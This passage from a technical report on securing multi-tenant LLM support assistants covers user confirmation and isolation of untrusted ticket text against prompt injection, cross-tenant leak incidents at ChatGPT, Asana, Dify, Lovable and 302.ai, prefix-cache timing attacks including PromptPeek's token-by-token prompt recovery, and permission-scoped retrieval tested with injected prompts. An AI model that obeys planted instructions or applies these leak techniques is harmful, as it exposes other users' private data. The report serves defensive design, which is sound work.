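It is hard to know which items in the context the model drew on, so the safe assumption is that it used all of them. Under that assumption, once the assistant has opened one confidential ticket, it can no longer write to an outsider for the rest of the session, even to confirm the opening hours. Starting a new session with an empty context lifts the restriction but loses the conversation.

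### Confirmation by the user

Willison advised Atlassian to require a person's approval before the model posts any reply that an attacker might see. Costello considers a human in the loop the only fix for ServiceNow, but concedes that it would undercut the automation customers pay for. Neither gives figures on how often users would catch a bad request.

A confirmation is useful only if it appears before the damaging step and shows what matters, and "Talked to Gmail" appeared too late. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting requires approval before a connected app performs an action, so it might have interrupted Check Point's attack before ChatGPT opened the mail. A user who had asked about the weather would probably have wondered why ChatGPT needed access to Gmail, but one who had asked for a summary of the morning's mail would have expected the request and approved it. The setting may not have covered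 the later step, in which ChatGPT wrote the data to the package service, because that step didn't go through a connected app.

Corvane should therefore ask Dana when data is about to leave, and the question should name the recipient and show the full text. The application has to build the question from the actual call, because the planted instruction can also influence a description written by the model.

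People also get used to approving requests. If the assistant asks Dana 30 times a day, she approves about 7,500 requests in a working year, and perhaps one of them is malicious. Corvane would do better to allow harmless actions automatically and ask for approval only for messages to new recipients.

### Separating untrusted text from private data

The application can also keep the outsider's text away from the model that has the private data and the tools. In one design, a model without tools or access to Alder's files reads each incoming ticket and fills in a form with the type of fault, chosen from a list of eight, and the date it occurred. Ordinary code checks that both values are valid. A second model, which can search Alder's files and draft replies, receives only the form. The outsider can still make the first model choose the wrong fault, but can't use the form to send the second model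 a new instruction.

The form has to stay this strict because, if the reading model may add a free-text summary, it can copy the planted instruction into that summary and pass it to the second model. Dividing ServiceNow's work among several agents did not give this protection, because the agent that read the ticket could send the others any request.

Another design sets the steps before any model reads the ticket. A planning model sees only Dana's question and writes a short plan to look up recent tickets on failed exports, summarise them and show her the summary. Ordinary code carries out the plan, and a model with no tools writes the summary. The planted text can spoil the summary, but it can't add a search for bank details or an email to the plan. The chat window must still block images, because the summary might include one that leaks any sensitive data in the genuine tickets.

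Fixing the plan in advance makes the assistant less flexible. Dana's question suits a three-step plan, but when an engineer tells the assistant to do whatever the ticket asks, the next step depends on text that an outsider may have written, so it can't be planned beforehand. Corvane could support such requests only by letting the model act on the ticket directly, with the sending tools switched off or a person approving each message.

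## Shared services and caches that mix tenants' data

Check Point's attack crossed from one ChatGPT account to another through a package service that both accounts used, but it needed a planted instruction. Shared software can also leak one client's data to another without one. Dana's question passes through several components that Alder and Birch share: a login session, the connector that looks up tickets, a tracing program, a file store and possibly a store of earlier answers. Each needs its own check on whose data it is handling, because a correct check in one doesn't protect the data in the next.

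### Sessions

When Dana logs in, Corvane's server creates a session, a record that links her browser to her account. The server uses the session to load her name, employer and chat history with every message. To avoid querying the main database each time, it keeps recently used records in a *cache*, a fast temporary store. If the cache returns a Birch employee's record for Dana, the later checks compound the error, because the tenant filter works as designed and selects Birch's files.

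ChatGPT had a fault of this kind in March 2023. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* explains that its servers kept user information in Redis, a widely used caching program, and reached it through an open-source library called redis-py. The library kept a pool of open connections, which different requests used in turn. The fault arose in four steps:

1. The server asked Redis for user A's data.
2. Something cancelled the request before the server had read the reply.
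3. The library put the connection back in the pool with A's reply still waiting in it.
4. A request for user B took the same connection and read A's reply.

Usually the reply was the wrong type of data, and B saw an error. When the type happened to match, the server accepted the reply and showed A's data to B. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a change that accidentally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Some users then saw the titles of other people's chats, and may also have seen the first message of someone else's new chat.

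The fault may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. These included names, email and payment addresses, and the last four digits and expiry date of a credit card. OpenAI gave no absolute number, but it believed that very few people's details had reached someone else, because the recipient had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit the subscription page during those hours.

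OpenAI worked with the library's maintainers to repair it and added a check that cached data belongs to the user who requested it. The check is the more general fix because it rejects another user's record whatever caused the mix-up. Corvane could do the same by storing the owner's identity in every cached record and comparing it with the session's user on every read.

### Connectors

Because the ticket lookup uses Corvane's service account, only the condition "client = Alder" in the query keeps Birch's tickets out of Dana's results. If a connector omits this condition or applies it incompletely, it returns other clients' data in response to ordinary questions.

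On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project management software, released an MCP server, a connector that let customers query their Asana data from AI applications such as ChatGPT. A fault in the server might have given users data from other organisations, though their own permissions still limited what they could get. Lee Neely, an editor of SANS's *NewsBites* (2025), took this to mean that users could reach other customers' data, but only the types they were allowed to see. According to UpGuard (2025), Asana found the fault on 4 June and took the server offline.

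TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data* reports that the fault affected about 1,000 of Asana's more than 130,000 customers. There was no sign that anyone had viewed another organisation's data. Asana notified customers on 16 June, offered them logs, and asked them to delete anything that wasn't theirs. Neely advised them to check AI-generated summaries and answers too, because an assistant could have included another firm's task without naming the firm. Asana reset every connection before the server came back on 17 June, so each customer had to reconnect manually.

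Asana's incident report gives no details of the coding error, according to Jessica Lyons of The Register. Adversa AI, a security company, published an unconfirmed explanation that the server cached responses and did not recheck which organisation was requesting them. That would be a fairly common mistake.

### Stored answers

Many clients ask Corvane's assistant the same questions, and generating each answer costs money. A *semantic cache* reduces this cost by reusing answers. The application turns a new question into an embedding and compares it with the embeddings of earlier questions. If the closest one is similar enough, the application returns the stored answer without running the search or the model.

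Suppose a Birch employee asked yesterday why an export had failed, and the assistant replied that the certificate from Northgate Bank had expired. That question's embedding is (4, 3, 1). Dana's is (4, 3, 0), as before, so the similarity is 25/(5 × √26), or 0.98. With a threshold of 0.95, the application sends Dana the answer it wrote for Birch. The tenant filter on the search and the login check on the ticket lookup don't prevent this, because the application never runs them.

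A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem, because two clients can type exactly the same question and score 1. The cache needs a *tenant key*, so that the application compares Dana's question only with earlier questions from Alder. A tenant key isn't enough if people at Alder have different access rights. If a director asks about the discounts in the contract, the stored answer could later go to a clerk who isn't allowed to read that appendix. The application also has to record which documents and tickets each answer drew on, and check that the next user is allowed to read them all.

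These restrictions reduce the savings. If 300 of 1,000 daily questions repeat an earlier one, but 240 of those repeat another client's question, a cache keyed by tenant can answer only 60. Corvane can answer some of the other 240 from a shared cache of answers that used only its own manuals and nothing about the user.

### Traces and uploaded files

Corvane's tracing software saves the full request and reply after the model answers. Dify, an open-source platform for building LLM applications, had a flaw at this step and three others nearby. Companies can install Dify on their own servers or use a cloud service that many tenants share. *DifyTap* (Shani and Zaban, 2026) describes the four flaws. Shani and Zaban work for Zafran Security, which sells software for finding such problems.

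Dify lets developers send an application's traces, including users' messages and the model's replies, to an outside monitoring service. When someone changed this setting, Dify checked that they had an account but not that they belonged to the tenant that owned the application. An attacker who could open a public application could learn its identifier and have Dify send a copy of every later conversation to their own monitoring account.

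The summary in *DifyTap* says this is possible without authentication, but its technical explanation says the attacker needs an account with rights to manage applications. CIRCL's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2026-41947* (2026) notes that anyone could register for Dify's cloud service for free, so the requirement gave little protection there.

**Document previews.** Dify let developers preview documents they had uploaded for retrieval, but it returned the first 3,000 characters of any document to any developer with an account who supplied the document's identifier. Files in conversations normally open through signed links that expire after five minutes, and the preview bypassed that protection. The identifiers are hard to guess, so an attacker would first have had to obtain one, for example from someone's browser history or through another flaw.

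In Dify, a user could attach someone else's file to a message by giving its identifier, then have the chatbot repeat the contents. Dify checked only that the file belonged to the same tenant, so Shani and Zaban don't count this among the three cross-tenant flaws. But if Corvane had built its assistant on Dify, Corvane would be Dify's tenant, and Alder and Birch would both be users of Corvane's application. The check would pass, and Birch's staff could read Alder's files.

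**Plugins.** Dify passed parts of some web requests to an internal service without checking them properly, so an attacker could redirect those requests to other internal addresses and insert another tenant's identifier. One of the two routes didn't require a login. This flaw had the highest severity score of the four, 9.4 out of 10, although at the time it mainly exposed performance data. Shani and Zaban warn that any function Dify later added to the internal service could also have become reachable.

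Zafran reported the first flaw on 14 December 2025. Dify released a partial fix on 19 May 2026 and a complete one, version 1.15.0, on 25 June. *DifyTap* doesn't say how many tenants had data exposed and reports no abuse. It counts tens of thousands of Dify installations on the internet, but an installation that serves only one company can't leak data between tenants.

Shared file handling is another risk. Until 21 December 2025, Dify's preview function read PDFs with a component that had a vulnerability publicly known since June 2024. An attacker could have triggered it by uploading a malicious PDF and previewing it. Shani and Zaban recommend updating such components and running them in a sandbox, separated from the rest of the system.

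### Saved conversations and open storage

Lovable lets people build software by describing it to an AI. Originally, anyone could see a public project's source code and the conversation that produced it. Projects on the free plan were public by default, and making one private required a paid plan. The company withdrew access to these chats and code during 2025. In February 2026, while merging its permission systems, it "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects", according to a statement quoted in The Stack's *Lovable spews user data, says chats were meant to be publicly accessible*.

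From 3 February to 20 April 2026, anyone with a Lovable account and a link to a public project could potentially read its chat history and source code, according to Lovable's *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026). Private projects were not affected. Sifted's *Lovable denies data breach* reports that the researcher who made the problem public described finding names, email addresses and dates of birth in one chat history, and that screenshots appeared to confirm this. Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach* adds that he claimed to have seen login credentials. He said the exposure happened because the server checked that he was logged in but not that he was allowed to open the project he requested.

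Lovable first replied that it had not suffered a data breach and that its documentation had failed to explain what "public" meant. Two days after the disclosure, it called that reply dismissive and acknowledged the faulty change. Its point about public projects is partly fair, because the system was following a visibility setting. But many users had thought "public" referred only to the finished website, and Lovable had already decided to close access to the chats. When it published its account, the company was still reviewing how many projects other users had opened and did not give a number.

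Researchers had been reporting the problem since 22 February through HackerOne, a company that receives vulnerability reports for other organisations. HackerOne's staff closed the reports because Lovable's instructions still described open chats as intended behaviour. Lovable fixed the fault within two hours of the public disclosure.

The researcher also disputed part of the history, saying Lovable had never protected older projects. His evidence was that he was denied access to a project created in April 2026. New projects were private by default by then, so this doesn't show whether Lovable had ever restricted access to older public ones.

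302.ai is a Hong Kong service that gives customers access to many companies' models. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the service left a storage area on Microsoft's Azure cloud open to anyone, even people without an account. The storage area held 17.6 million files (22.72 terabytes). Most of the volume was images, video and audio, but there were also more than 144,000 chat logs and over 26,000 archives containing conversations, summaries and attached files. Some logs included home addresses and dates of birth.

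The Cybernews team found the storage area on 2 August 2026, reported it on 11 August, and saw that it had closed on 8 September. Nobody has published when it first became public or how many people's data it held. The team had no evidence that criminals had copied anything. The logs included conversations from a manufacturer's support chatbot. Even a perfect permission check in the chatbot couldn't have protected them, because visitors to the storage area didn't go through the chatbot.

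### Familiar faults, longer records

| Case | Cause | Period | Number affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2023 | A reused connection delivered another user's data | Nine hours, for payment details | 1.2% of Plus subscribers active in that window, for payment details |
| Asana, 2025 | Not disclosed | 1 May to 4 June | About 1,000 customers |
| Dify, 2026 | Missing ownership checks and unchecked internal requests | Start unknown; fully patched on 25 June | Not published |
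| Lovable, 2026 | A change to permissions reopened public projects | 3 February to 20 April | Not published |
| 302.ai, 2026 | Publicly accessible storage | Start unknown; closed by 8 September | Over 144,000 chat logs; people not counted |

Apart from Asana's undisclosed error, these are ordinary web faults. CIRCL files Dify's trace flaw under "authorization bypass through user-controlled key", a standard category in which a user supplies an identifier and the server doesn't check who owns the item. A photo-sharing site could have the same fault. Exploiting Dify's attachment flaw required a chatbot to read out the file, but the mistake was again a missing ownership check in the server.

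The main change with an LLM application is that its records are longer and reveal more. On a traditional support form, Dana would have entered her name and a line about the export. In a chat, she may explain what she has tried, paste part of an invoice and mention a dispute with a supplier. The trace also contains the hidden context, which for this one question includes Alder's setup notes and two tickets with staff telephone numbers. Those items came from systems with their own permissions, but a single permission covers the whole trace, so one missing check exposes them all.

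### Stored computation

Companies that run models also cache some of the model's computation. For every token, the model computes lists of numbers called *keys* and *values*, which it uses again when it processes later tokens. They depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so if two requests start with the same 3,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once and reuse them. The stored keys and values are called the *KV cache*, and a *prefix cache* is a KV cache that the server keeps for later requests with the same beginning. The server can reuse the cache only up to the first token that differs.

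When a prompt begins with the same text as one sent recently, a prefix cache lets the model skip part of the computation and start answering sooner. The time to the first token therefore reveals whether someone has recently sent the same beginning, although the cache never gives one customer another's text.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model provider shares one cache among all its customers, and that a response starts after 200 milliseconds plus 0.1 milliseconds for each token that isn't in the cache. Investment firms use a published questionnaire of 3,000 tokens to assess takeover targets, and put the target's name at the top. A competitor wants to know whether anyone is assessing Alder Freight. It sends the questionnaire with Alder's name and measures the delay:

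- If nobody has sent this text recently, the first token takes 200 + 0.1 × 3,000 = 500 milliseconds.
- If someone has, almost nothing remains to compute and it takes about 200 milliseconds.

Network delays make the timing difference harder to detect. If they vary with a standard deviation of 90 milliseconds, and the competitor treats any response under 350 milliseconds as a match, it will be wrong about 5% of the time, whether or not there was a match. It can't confirm the result by repeating the test, because its first request fills the cache and the next one will be fast regardless.

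The name would be much harder to detect at the end of the questionnaire. Any guess would match the 3,000 tokens before it, so a correct guess would save only the time needed to process the name's three tokens, or 0.3 milliseconds. Averaging the 90 milliseconds of noise down to 0.3 would take (90/0.3)² = 90,000 independent measurements. Timing is therefore much better for confirming a long text that the attacker already has than for discovering an unknown word.

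### An audit of commercial services

To find out which commercial services shared caches, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters, which nobody else could have sent. In the main tests, a "victim" account sent a prompt up to 25 times. An "attacker" account then sent one that matched its first 95%, and the researchers timed the reply. For comparison, they also timed replies to entirely new prompts. They collected 250 timings of each kind and calculated

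D = maxₜ [F_match(t) − F_new(t)]

where F(t) is the share of replies that had started by time t. If 80% of the matching prompts but only 20% of the new ones had received a first token within 300 milliseconds, D would be at least 0.6. The researchers reported caching only when chance would produce so large a gap less than once in 100 million tests, with a stricter limit where they ran several tests on one service. They began with one account in both roles, then used two accounts in the same organisation where possible, and finally two unconnected accounts.

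Tests detected caching at eight providers. Unconnected customers shared a cache at seven of these providers: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. For OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache was for an embedding model. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within an organisation, as both companies' documentation stated. For most services, the victim had to send a prompt only once for the tests to detect a match. The tests generally scored around 0.8 at distinguishing matching prompts from new ones, where guessing would score about 0.5. Scores fell towards 0.5 when the prompts or their matching beginnings were short.

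The audit covered caches that match the exact beginning of a prompt, but Gu and colleagues expected semantic caches to be vulnerable to similar timing attacks. Keying semantic caches by tenant would prevent both these attacks and the direct leak of stored answers.

Gu and colleagues reported their findings to the providers in October 2024 and waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations or updating their documentation, and OpenAI fixed its embedding service. The audit therefore describes the services as they were in autumn 2024 and can't show which ones share caches today.

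DeepSeek's service reported how many tokens of each prompt came from the cache. The researchers detected no difference in its response times, but the reported counts let them confirm that it kept each user's cache separate. If a provider reported these counts while sharing its cache between customers, an attacker could use them instead of measuring response times.

### Recovering a prompt token by token

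Gu and colleagues also tried to extract unknown prompts, but couldn't reliably detect one additional cached token. In *I Know What You Asked*, presented at the NDSS security conference, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by observing the order of replies instead of their speed. They studied SGLang, an open-source program for running models. When requests are waiting, SGLang first serves those whose opening text has the longest match in its cache, so a difference of one token can change the order.

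The PromptPeek attack uses a local model to guess likely next tokens for a partly recovered prompt. It sends each guess as a separate request, with groups of dummy requests before and after. The dummies end in the same unlikely token and soon match their own copies in the cache. A correct guess matches the victim's prompt to the same length, so its reply arrives between the replies to the two groups of dummies. Wrong guesses match one token fewer, so their replies arrive after both groups. The attacker adds the correct token to the recovered prompt and repeats the process.

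Wu and colleagues ran SGLang with Llama 2 13B on a single GPU. The paper's reported success rates of 95% to 99% include prompts that PromptPeek partially recovered. The table counts only complete recoveries.

| Kind of prompt | Prompts tested | Whole prompt, with no prior knowledge | User's input, with the template known | Average guesses per input, with the template known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
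| Templates with blanks to fill in | 180 | 56 (31%) | 170 (94%) | 3,115 |
| Role descriptions with a request | 153 | 120 (78%) | 151 (99%) | 1,234 |
| Instructions with a text to work on | 1,000 | 899 (90%) | 997 (99.7%) | 948 |

An attacker who knows the template has less to guess and a better idea of what belongs in each blank. With a template for a diet and exercise plan, the attacker recovered the user's sex, age, weight and height in 60 guesses. Rare words are much harder to guess. One fragment of "Frankish" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with it.

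These counts leave out the dummy requests. Wu and colleagues recommend sending more dummies than the server can process at once, both before and after the guesses. Their server could process 16 requests at once, and in these tests they sent one guess at a time, so each guess should have needed at least 34 dummies. An input that took 948 guesses would therefore have required more than 33,000 requests, which a provider that monitored its traffic would almost certainly notice.

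The test was also easier for the attacker than a public service would be. The attacker and the victim used the same GPU, whereas a large provider may send their requests to different machines. The local model was the same as the target. In a separate test, the attack recovered less of each prompt once more than 200 people were using the server, because their requests pushed the victim's prompt out of memory. An attacker using PromptPeek also can't normally choose the victim.

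*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) states that enough probes can recover a user's complete input. The papers it cites for this include PromptPeek and a simulated attack that Gu and colleagues considered an unlikely threat in practice, since it ran without network delays and needed over 200 measurements per token. The evidence supports the claim for a small server that a few companies share, but nobody in these studies recovered a stranger's prompt from a public service.

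ByteDance acknowledged the weakness that Wu and colleagues reported, and SGLang's developers were discussing changes when the paper appeared.

### Separate caches and their cost

Giving every customer a separate cache prevents all these attacks, because one customer's requests can no longer match another's. Gu and colleagues expect this to preserve most of the speed gained from caching, since different users rarely send prompts with long identical beginnings. That assumption is reasonable for people typing their own prompts, but not for Corvane, whose clients all send the same system prompt and tool definitions.

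Suppose that shared beginning has 3,000 tokens and Corvane runs its own model. Wu and colleagues estimate that the KV cache takes roughly one megabyte per token, although newer models need less. At that size, one shared copy would take about 3 gigabytes, while separate copies for 40 active clients would take 120, more than the 80 gigabytes of memory on the GPU they used. With separate copies, each client's first request would also take 300 milliseconds longer at the invented speed used above. That delay would average 6 milliseconds per request for a client that sent 50 requests before its cache expired, but a client that sent only one in that time would wait the full 300 every time.

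Corvane can avoid most of this cost by sharing only the part of the context that contains no client's data. It can place a random string, different for each client, directly after the tool definitions. Every client reuses the computation up to that point, and nothing after the string can match another client's request. A Birch employee can't reach Alder's cached data by typing Alder's string, because the employee's message comes after Birch's own string in the context.

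If Corvane rents a model instead, it can't rely on the provider to separate its clients, because a provider that keeps one cache per organisation will put all of Corvane's requests in the same cache. Promptfoo's *Side Channel* summarises KeyPooling, a study of gateways that forward many customers' requests to a provider. In five configurations that deliberately pooled customers under shared keys, one customer's requests reused computation from another's. The summary doesn't show how many commercial gateways work this way. Corvane could open a separate provider account for each client, but the clients would then no longer share a cached copy of the system prompt.

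Other defences keep some sharing. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing* proposes SafeKV, which shares only cache entries it classifies as safe. According to Promptfoo's *KV Cache Sharing Timing Side Channel*, SafeKV's first stage uses patterns to find email addresses, telephone numbers and similar details. Such patterns would not catch a sentence about a planned takeover, so the later stages have to detect it. If they miss it, the text goes into the shared cache.

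A provider can also delay replies to cached prompts until they take as long as uncached ones. Users then lose the speedup from caching, but the provider still saves computation. Wu and colleagues suggest that SGLang move a request ahead in the queue only if it matches several more tokens, not just one. If each token has ten plausible candidates, an attacker who must guess four tokens at once has 10,000 possibilities to try, instead of 10 for a single token.

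## Scoping data access to the user

Separate caches stop one client's requests from revealing another's, but they don't help if the application has already put Birch's notes into Dana's context. To prevent that, code outside the model has to use a verified identity to decide what may enter the context. The model can't make this decision safely because it receives only text, and Dana could falsely claim to work for Birch.

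Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule as a condition on the search. For a user u and a question q, the application may retrieve only

{ d ∈ D : relevance(q, d) > θ and P(u, d) = permit }

where D is the document collection, θ the minimum relevance and P the access policy. Ordinary retrieval applies only the condition on relevance. Their design assumes that the model may reveal anything it receives, so the policy check has to come before the text reaches the model.

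Some researchers have asked a language model to apply the policy instead. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a chain of model-based filters that check questions and documents against the user's role. On an artificial data set, the chain made the right decision 85% of the time, which the paper says isn't good enough for deployment. According to *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG systems, a simple fixed filter did better, scoring 0.93 to 0.94 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, against 0.89 for the model-based chain. The survey also reports that the share of relevant cases caught by a confidentiality filter fell to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about, so an employee could get past such a filter by accident.

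### One request, step by step

Suppose Corvane rebuilds its assistant around verified identity, and Dana asks why last night's export failed:

1. Dana logs in, and the login service issues a signed token containing her user ID, employer, groups and an expiry time. With each message, Corvane's server checks the signature and the expiry time, and that the login service issued the token for this application.
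2. The server reads the tenant (Alder) and the groups (accounts and all staff) from the token. If the token names no tenant, the server rejects the request. It never takes these values from Dana's message, from the model or from a field that her browser could change.
3. The server loads the memory stored under Alder and Dana's user ID.
4. It searches Corvane's manuals and Alder's documents, and adds the tenant and group conditions itself.
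5. It builds the context and calls the model, which requests a ticket lookup for "failed export". The lookup no longer has a parameter for the client, so the model can't ask for Birch's tickets.
6. The server obtains a short-lived token that carries Dana's rights and uses it for the lookup. The ticket database returns only tickets that she may read.
7. The server adds those tickets to the context, and the model writes the answer.

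If Dana claims to work for Birch, her words may change which of Alder's chunks rank highest, but not whose chunks the search considers.

The server also logs every access decision. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI systems in companies, lists the minimum each entry should contain: the query, the identity of the user or agent, the decision, the identifiers and versions of the sources, and a reason code for allowing, denying or redacting. If Alder discovers that someone mislabelled a salary file, Corvane can use this log to find every request that retrieved it. The log doesn't need the file's text, and storing it would create another copy to protect.

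### Separate indexes, namespaces and filters

Corvane can store each client's documents in a separate index, store them in a separate *namespace* (a named section of one database), or keep all clients' documents in one index and filter by label.

| Arrangement | What separates Alder from Birch | What happens if the server omits the tenant | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate indexes | Each client has its own index, which can have its own credentials | The server has no index to search | Corvane must run, update and back up every index |
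| Namespaces | Each search names a section of the database | The database returns an error or searches a default section, depending on the product | Corvane must copy shared documents or search several sections and merge the results |
| Shared index with filters | Each chunk has a label, and each search a condition | The search covers every client's documents | Every search depends on a correct filter, and every chunk on a correct label |

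Separate indexes are the safest when a developer makes a mistake, because a query that leaves out the tenant fails noticeably, while the same query on a shared index returns a normal-looking answer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a claims-handling system that combines several methods. It filters by label during the search, checks the results again afterwards, and keeps the most restricted class of documents in a separate namespace.

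Corvane could give each client a namespace, put its own manuals in another, and search both for Dana's question. Inside Alder's namespace, it would still need to filter files by group, because a clerk and a director may have access to different files. If each group had its own namespace, Corvane would have to store a copy of each shared file for every group that uses it.

An application that follows links in a knowledge graph has to check permission again at each step. Xu and colleagues list these checks among the authorisation defences for RAG, along with AC-RAG, which builds detailed permission rules into retrieval.

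### Filtering before or after the search

Suppose the shared index holds 100,000 chunks, 2,000 of which (2%) belong to Alder, and the application wants the ten best chunks for Dana.

An application that filters *after* the search gets the ten best chunks in the whole index and discards those that aren't Alder's. If Alder's chunks were spread evenly through the ranking, an average of 0.2 chunks would remain. The chance of none remaining is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so most questions would get no documents.

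The application can compensate by fetching more. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, define an inflation factor, which is the number of chunks in the index divided by the number that the user may read:

λ = 100,000 / 2,000 = 50

The application would therefore fetch 10 × 50 = 500 chunks. That would leave ten on average, but about 46% of searches would end up with fewer. To get at least ten in 95% of searches, the application would have to fetch nearly 800. Real rankings are less even. A question about fuel surcharges would put Alder's documents near the top, but for a question about failed exports, they would compete with every client's setup notes.

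An application that filters *before* the search considers only Alder's 2,000 chunks and returns the best ten. With so few chunks, it can compare the question with each one. In tests by Han and colleagues, this was faster than using a search index for groups of up to roughly 2,900 vectors.

Larger collections need an approximate index. The common HNSW type links each chunk to similar ones. A search moves along these links towards the question and keeps a list of the best candidates. Permissions complicate this, because a search that avoids forbidden chunks may lose the path to permitted ones, while a search that passes through them wastes time. On their machine, Han and colleagues estimated the cost of a search as

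0.0821 · log₂ N + 0.1159 · c + 2.311

where N is the number of vectors in the index and c the number of candidates the search keeps. For a tenant with 20,000 chunks in its own index and 100 candidates, this gives about 15. In a shared index of one million chunks, the same tenant has a 2% share, so the search must keep 5,000 candidates and the cost rises to 583, or about 39 times as much.

Where the filter runs also affects security. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes filtering after retrieval as insufficient by itself, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunks and only the filter keeps them from the model. Such filtering is useful as a second check. If the database itself filters after its vector search, forbidden chunks never reach the application, but the application may still receive too few results.

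### Measured speed and storage

*HONEYBEE* (2025), by Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, describes a compromise between one shared index and a separate index for every role, such as "accounts clerk". The software divides documents into overlapping groups, copying some into several groups, so that each search covers fewer documents the user isn't allowed to see. It chooses the groups by estimating how much time each extra copy will save.

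They compared this with *row-level security* in the database PostgreSQL, which applies a permission rule to every row. In their setup, PostgreSQL applied the rule after the vector search. The main tests used a million Wikipedia passages, 1,000 invented users and 100 invented roles. Memory use is relative to a single shared index, and HoneyBee's speed is relative to row-level security:

| Permission pattern | Share of documents an average user could read | Memory with one index per role | Memory with one index per combination of roles | HoneyBee's result |
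|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy, one role per user | 3.6% | 3.5× | 3.5× | 6× as fast with 1.4× the memory |
| Two layers of roles, up to 3 per user | 12.8% | 7× | 134× | Over 2× as fast with about 3× the memory |
| Two layers of roles, up to 9 per user | 28.5% | 7× | 408× | Little difference |
| Random permissions | 5.4% | 3.8× | 75× | 1.3× as fast with 1.9× the memory |

HoneyBee helps most when each user can read only a small share of the documents and permissions follow a clear hierarchy. Users with up to nine roles could read more than a quarter of the documents on average, and at that share filtering after the search already performed well. HoneyBee's advantage also grew when the application requested more results. For the top 100 documents in the hierarchy pattern, HoneyBee used 1.24 times the memory of row-level security but was 13.5 times as fast, because row-level security had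 to examine more than 3,000 candidates.

VEDA, Han and colleagues' method, groups documents by the exact set of roles that may read them, then copies or merges groups within a storage limit. At query time, it first searches groups that contain only permitted documents. It searches further in a mixed group only if that group might contain something closer to the question. On three data sets, VEDA was on average 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee and 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as another method, SIEVE. Han and colleagues ran the comparison themselves, with artificial permissions and, in most tests, 10% extra storage.

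They also measured how many of the ten best permitted results each method found. When the question resembled material the user couldn't read, a shared index with filtering found 90% to 93% of them. ACORN-1, a method that filters while moving through a shared index, found fewer than 40% in every version of the test. VEDA found at least 99%. Missing results give Dana a worse answer without leaking anything, but a developer who sees many poor answers may be tempted to loosen the filter.

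Corvane probably doesn't need any of these systems to separate its clients, because namespaces already do that. The measurements are more relevant to a large company whose departments share many documents.

### When permissions change

A permission change can require updating many chunk labels. If a folder holds 10,000 files and each file is cut into 20 chunks, changing the folder's permissions affects 200,000 labels. Until the update finishes, some searches will use the old permissions.

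Corvane can reduce these updates by storing group names instead of people's names. Each payroll chunk then lists the payroll group, and the server looks up Dana's groups when she asks a question. If Dana leaves the payroll team, nobody has to edit any chunks. But a token issued before the change still lists her old group until it expires. Corvane can keep tokens short-lived, or look up the groups again for sensitive collections.

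Changing a file's own permissions still requires new labels. *Accurate and Efficient Metadata Filtering in Pinecone's Serverless Vector Database* (Ingber and Liberty, 2025) describes a setting in which labels can change independently of the vector index, so a new label needn't require rebuilding the index. Corvane can also check the user's access to the final ten chunks in the original file store before adding them to the context. Ten checks add little work and catch labels that don't yet reflect a recent revocation. They can't restore a chunk that an outdated label wrongly excluded.

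Systems that group documents by role have more to rearrange when access changes. HoneyBee can assign a new user to existing groups without moving any documents. It can also add or delete a role by updating only the affected groups, but after several additions its searches became slower than after a complete rebuild. Han and colleagues leave the problem of handling continuous revocations efficiently to future work.

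### A test with three tenants

Arceo and Narsing of Red Hat built their design into OGX, an open-source framework formerly called Llama Stack. It labels each document with an owner when the document arrives, checks permissions during retrieval and lets all tenants share one model.

They tested it with three invented tenants (finance, engineering and legal), each with 100 documents of about 512 tokens on partly overlapping subjects. In each configuration, they sent 300 requests for another tenant's material, such as a finance user asking for engineering documents. They also sent 90 prompt injections that tried to override instructions, impersonate a role, exploit debugging functions or manipulate the context.

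The configurations differed in whether the search checked permissions and whether the *orchestration* software ran on the client or the server. This software calls the model, carries out its tool requests and returns the results. A request counted as a leak if the search returned at least one forbidden chunk.

| Orchestration | Permission check | Cross-tenant requests that leaked | Injections that leaked |
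|---|---|---|---|
| Client | No | 100% | 72 of 90 (80%) |
| Client | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |
| Server | No | 98% | 56 of 90 (62%) |
| Server | Yes | 0% | 0 of 90 |

The leak rates without a check were high because every request asked for another tenant's documents and nothing stopped the search from returning them. These rates don't show how often ordinary questions would cause leaks. In a separate benchmark with artificial embeddings, where different tenants' documents were very similar, 52% of unchecked queries leaked.

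The injections leaked less often than the plain requests, probably because their extra wording made them less similar to the documents. The search returned forbidden documents because they were relevant and nothing checked permissions. Once a check was added, the wording of an injection made no difference, because the code that checks permissions doesn't use the question.

Client-side orchestration also leaked nothing when the search checked permissions, but this depends on the client calling the protected search. If the server still offers an unprotected search, an attacker can modify the client to call that instead. With server-side orchestration, the user controls only the request, and the server always applies the check.

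The protected search took about 19 milliseconds longer, mostly for authentication, while the model took three to seven seconds. Moving the orchestration to the server added about three seconds to a complete answer. With 25 simultaneous requests, the rate fell from 5.4 to 4.2 per second on the client side when the permission check was added, but rose from 2.2 to 2.6 on the server side. Arceo and Narsing conclude that the check doesn't reduce the number of requests the system can handle, though these figures are less clear.

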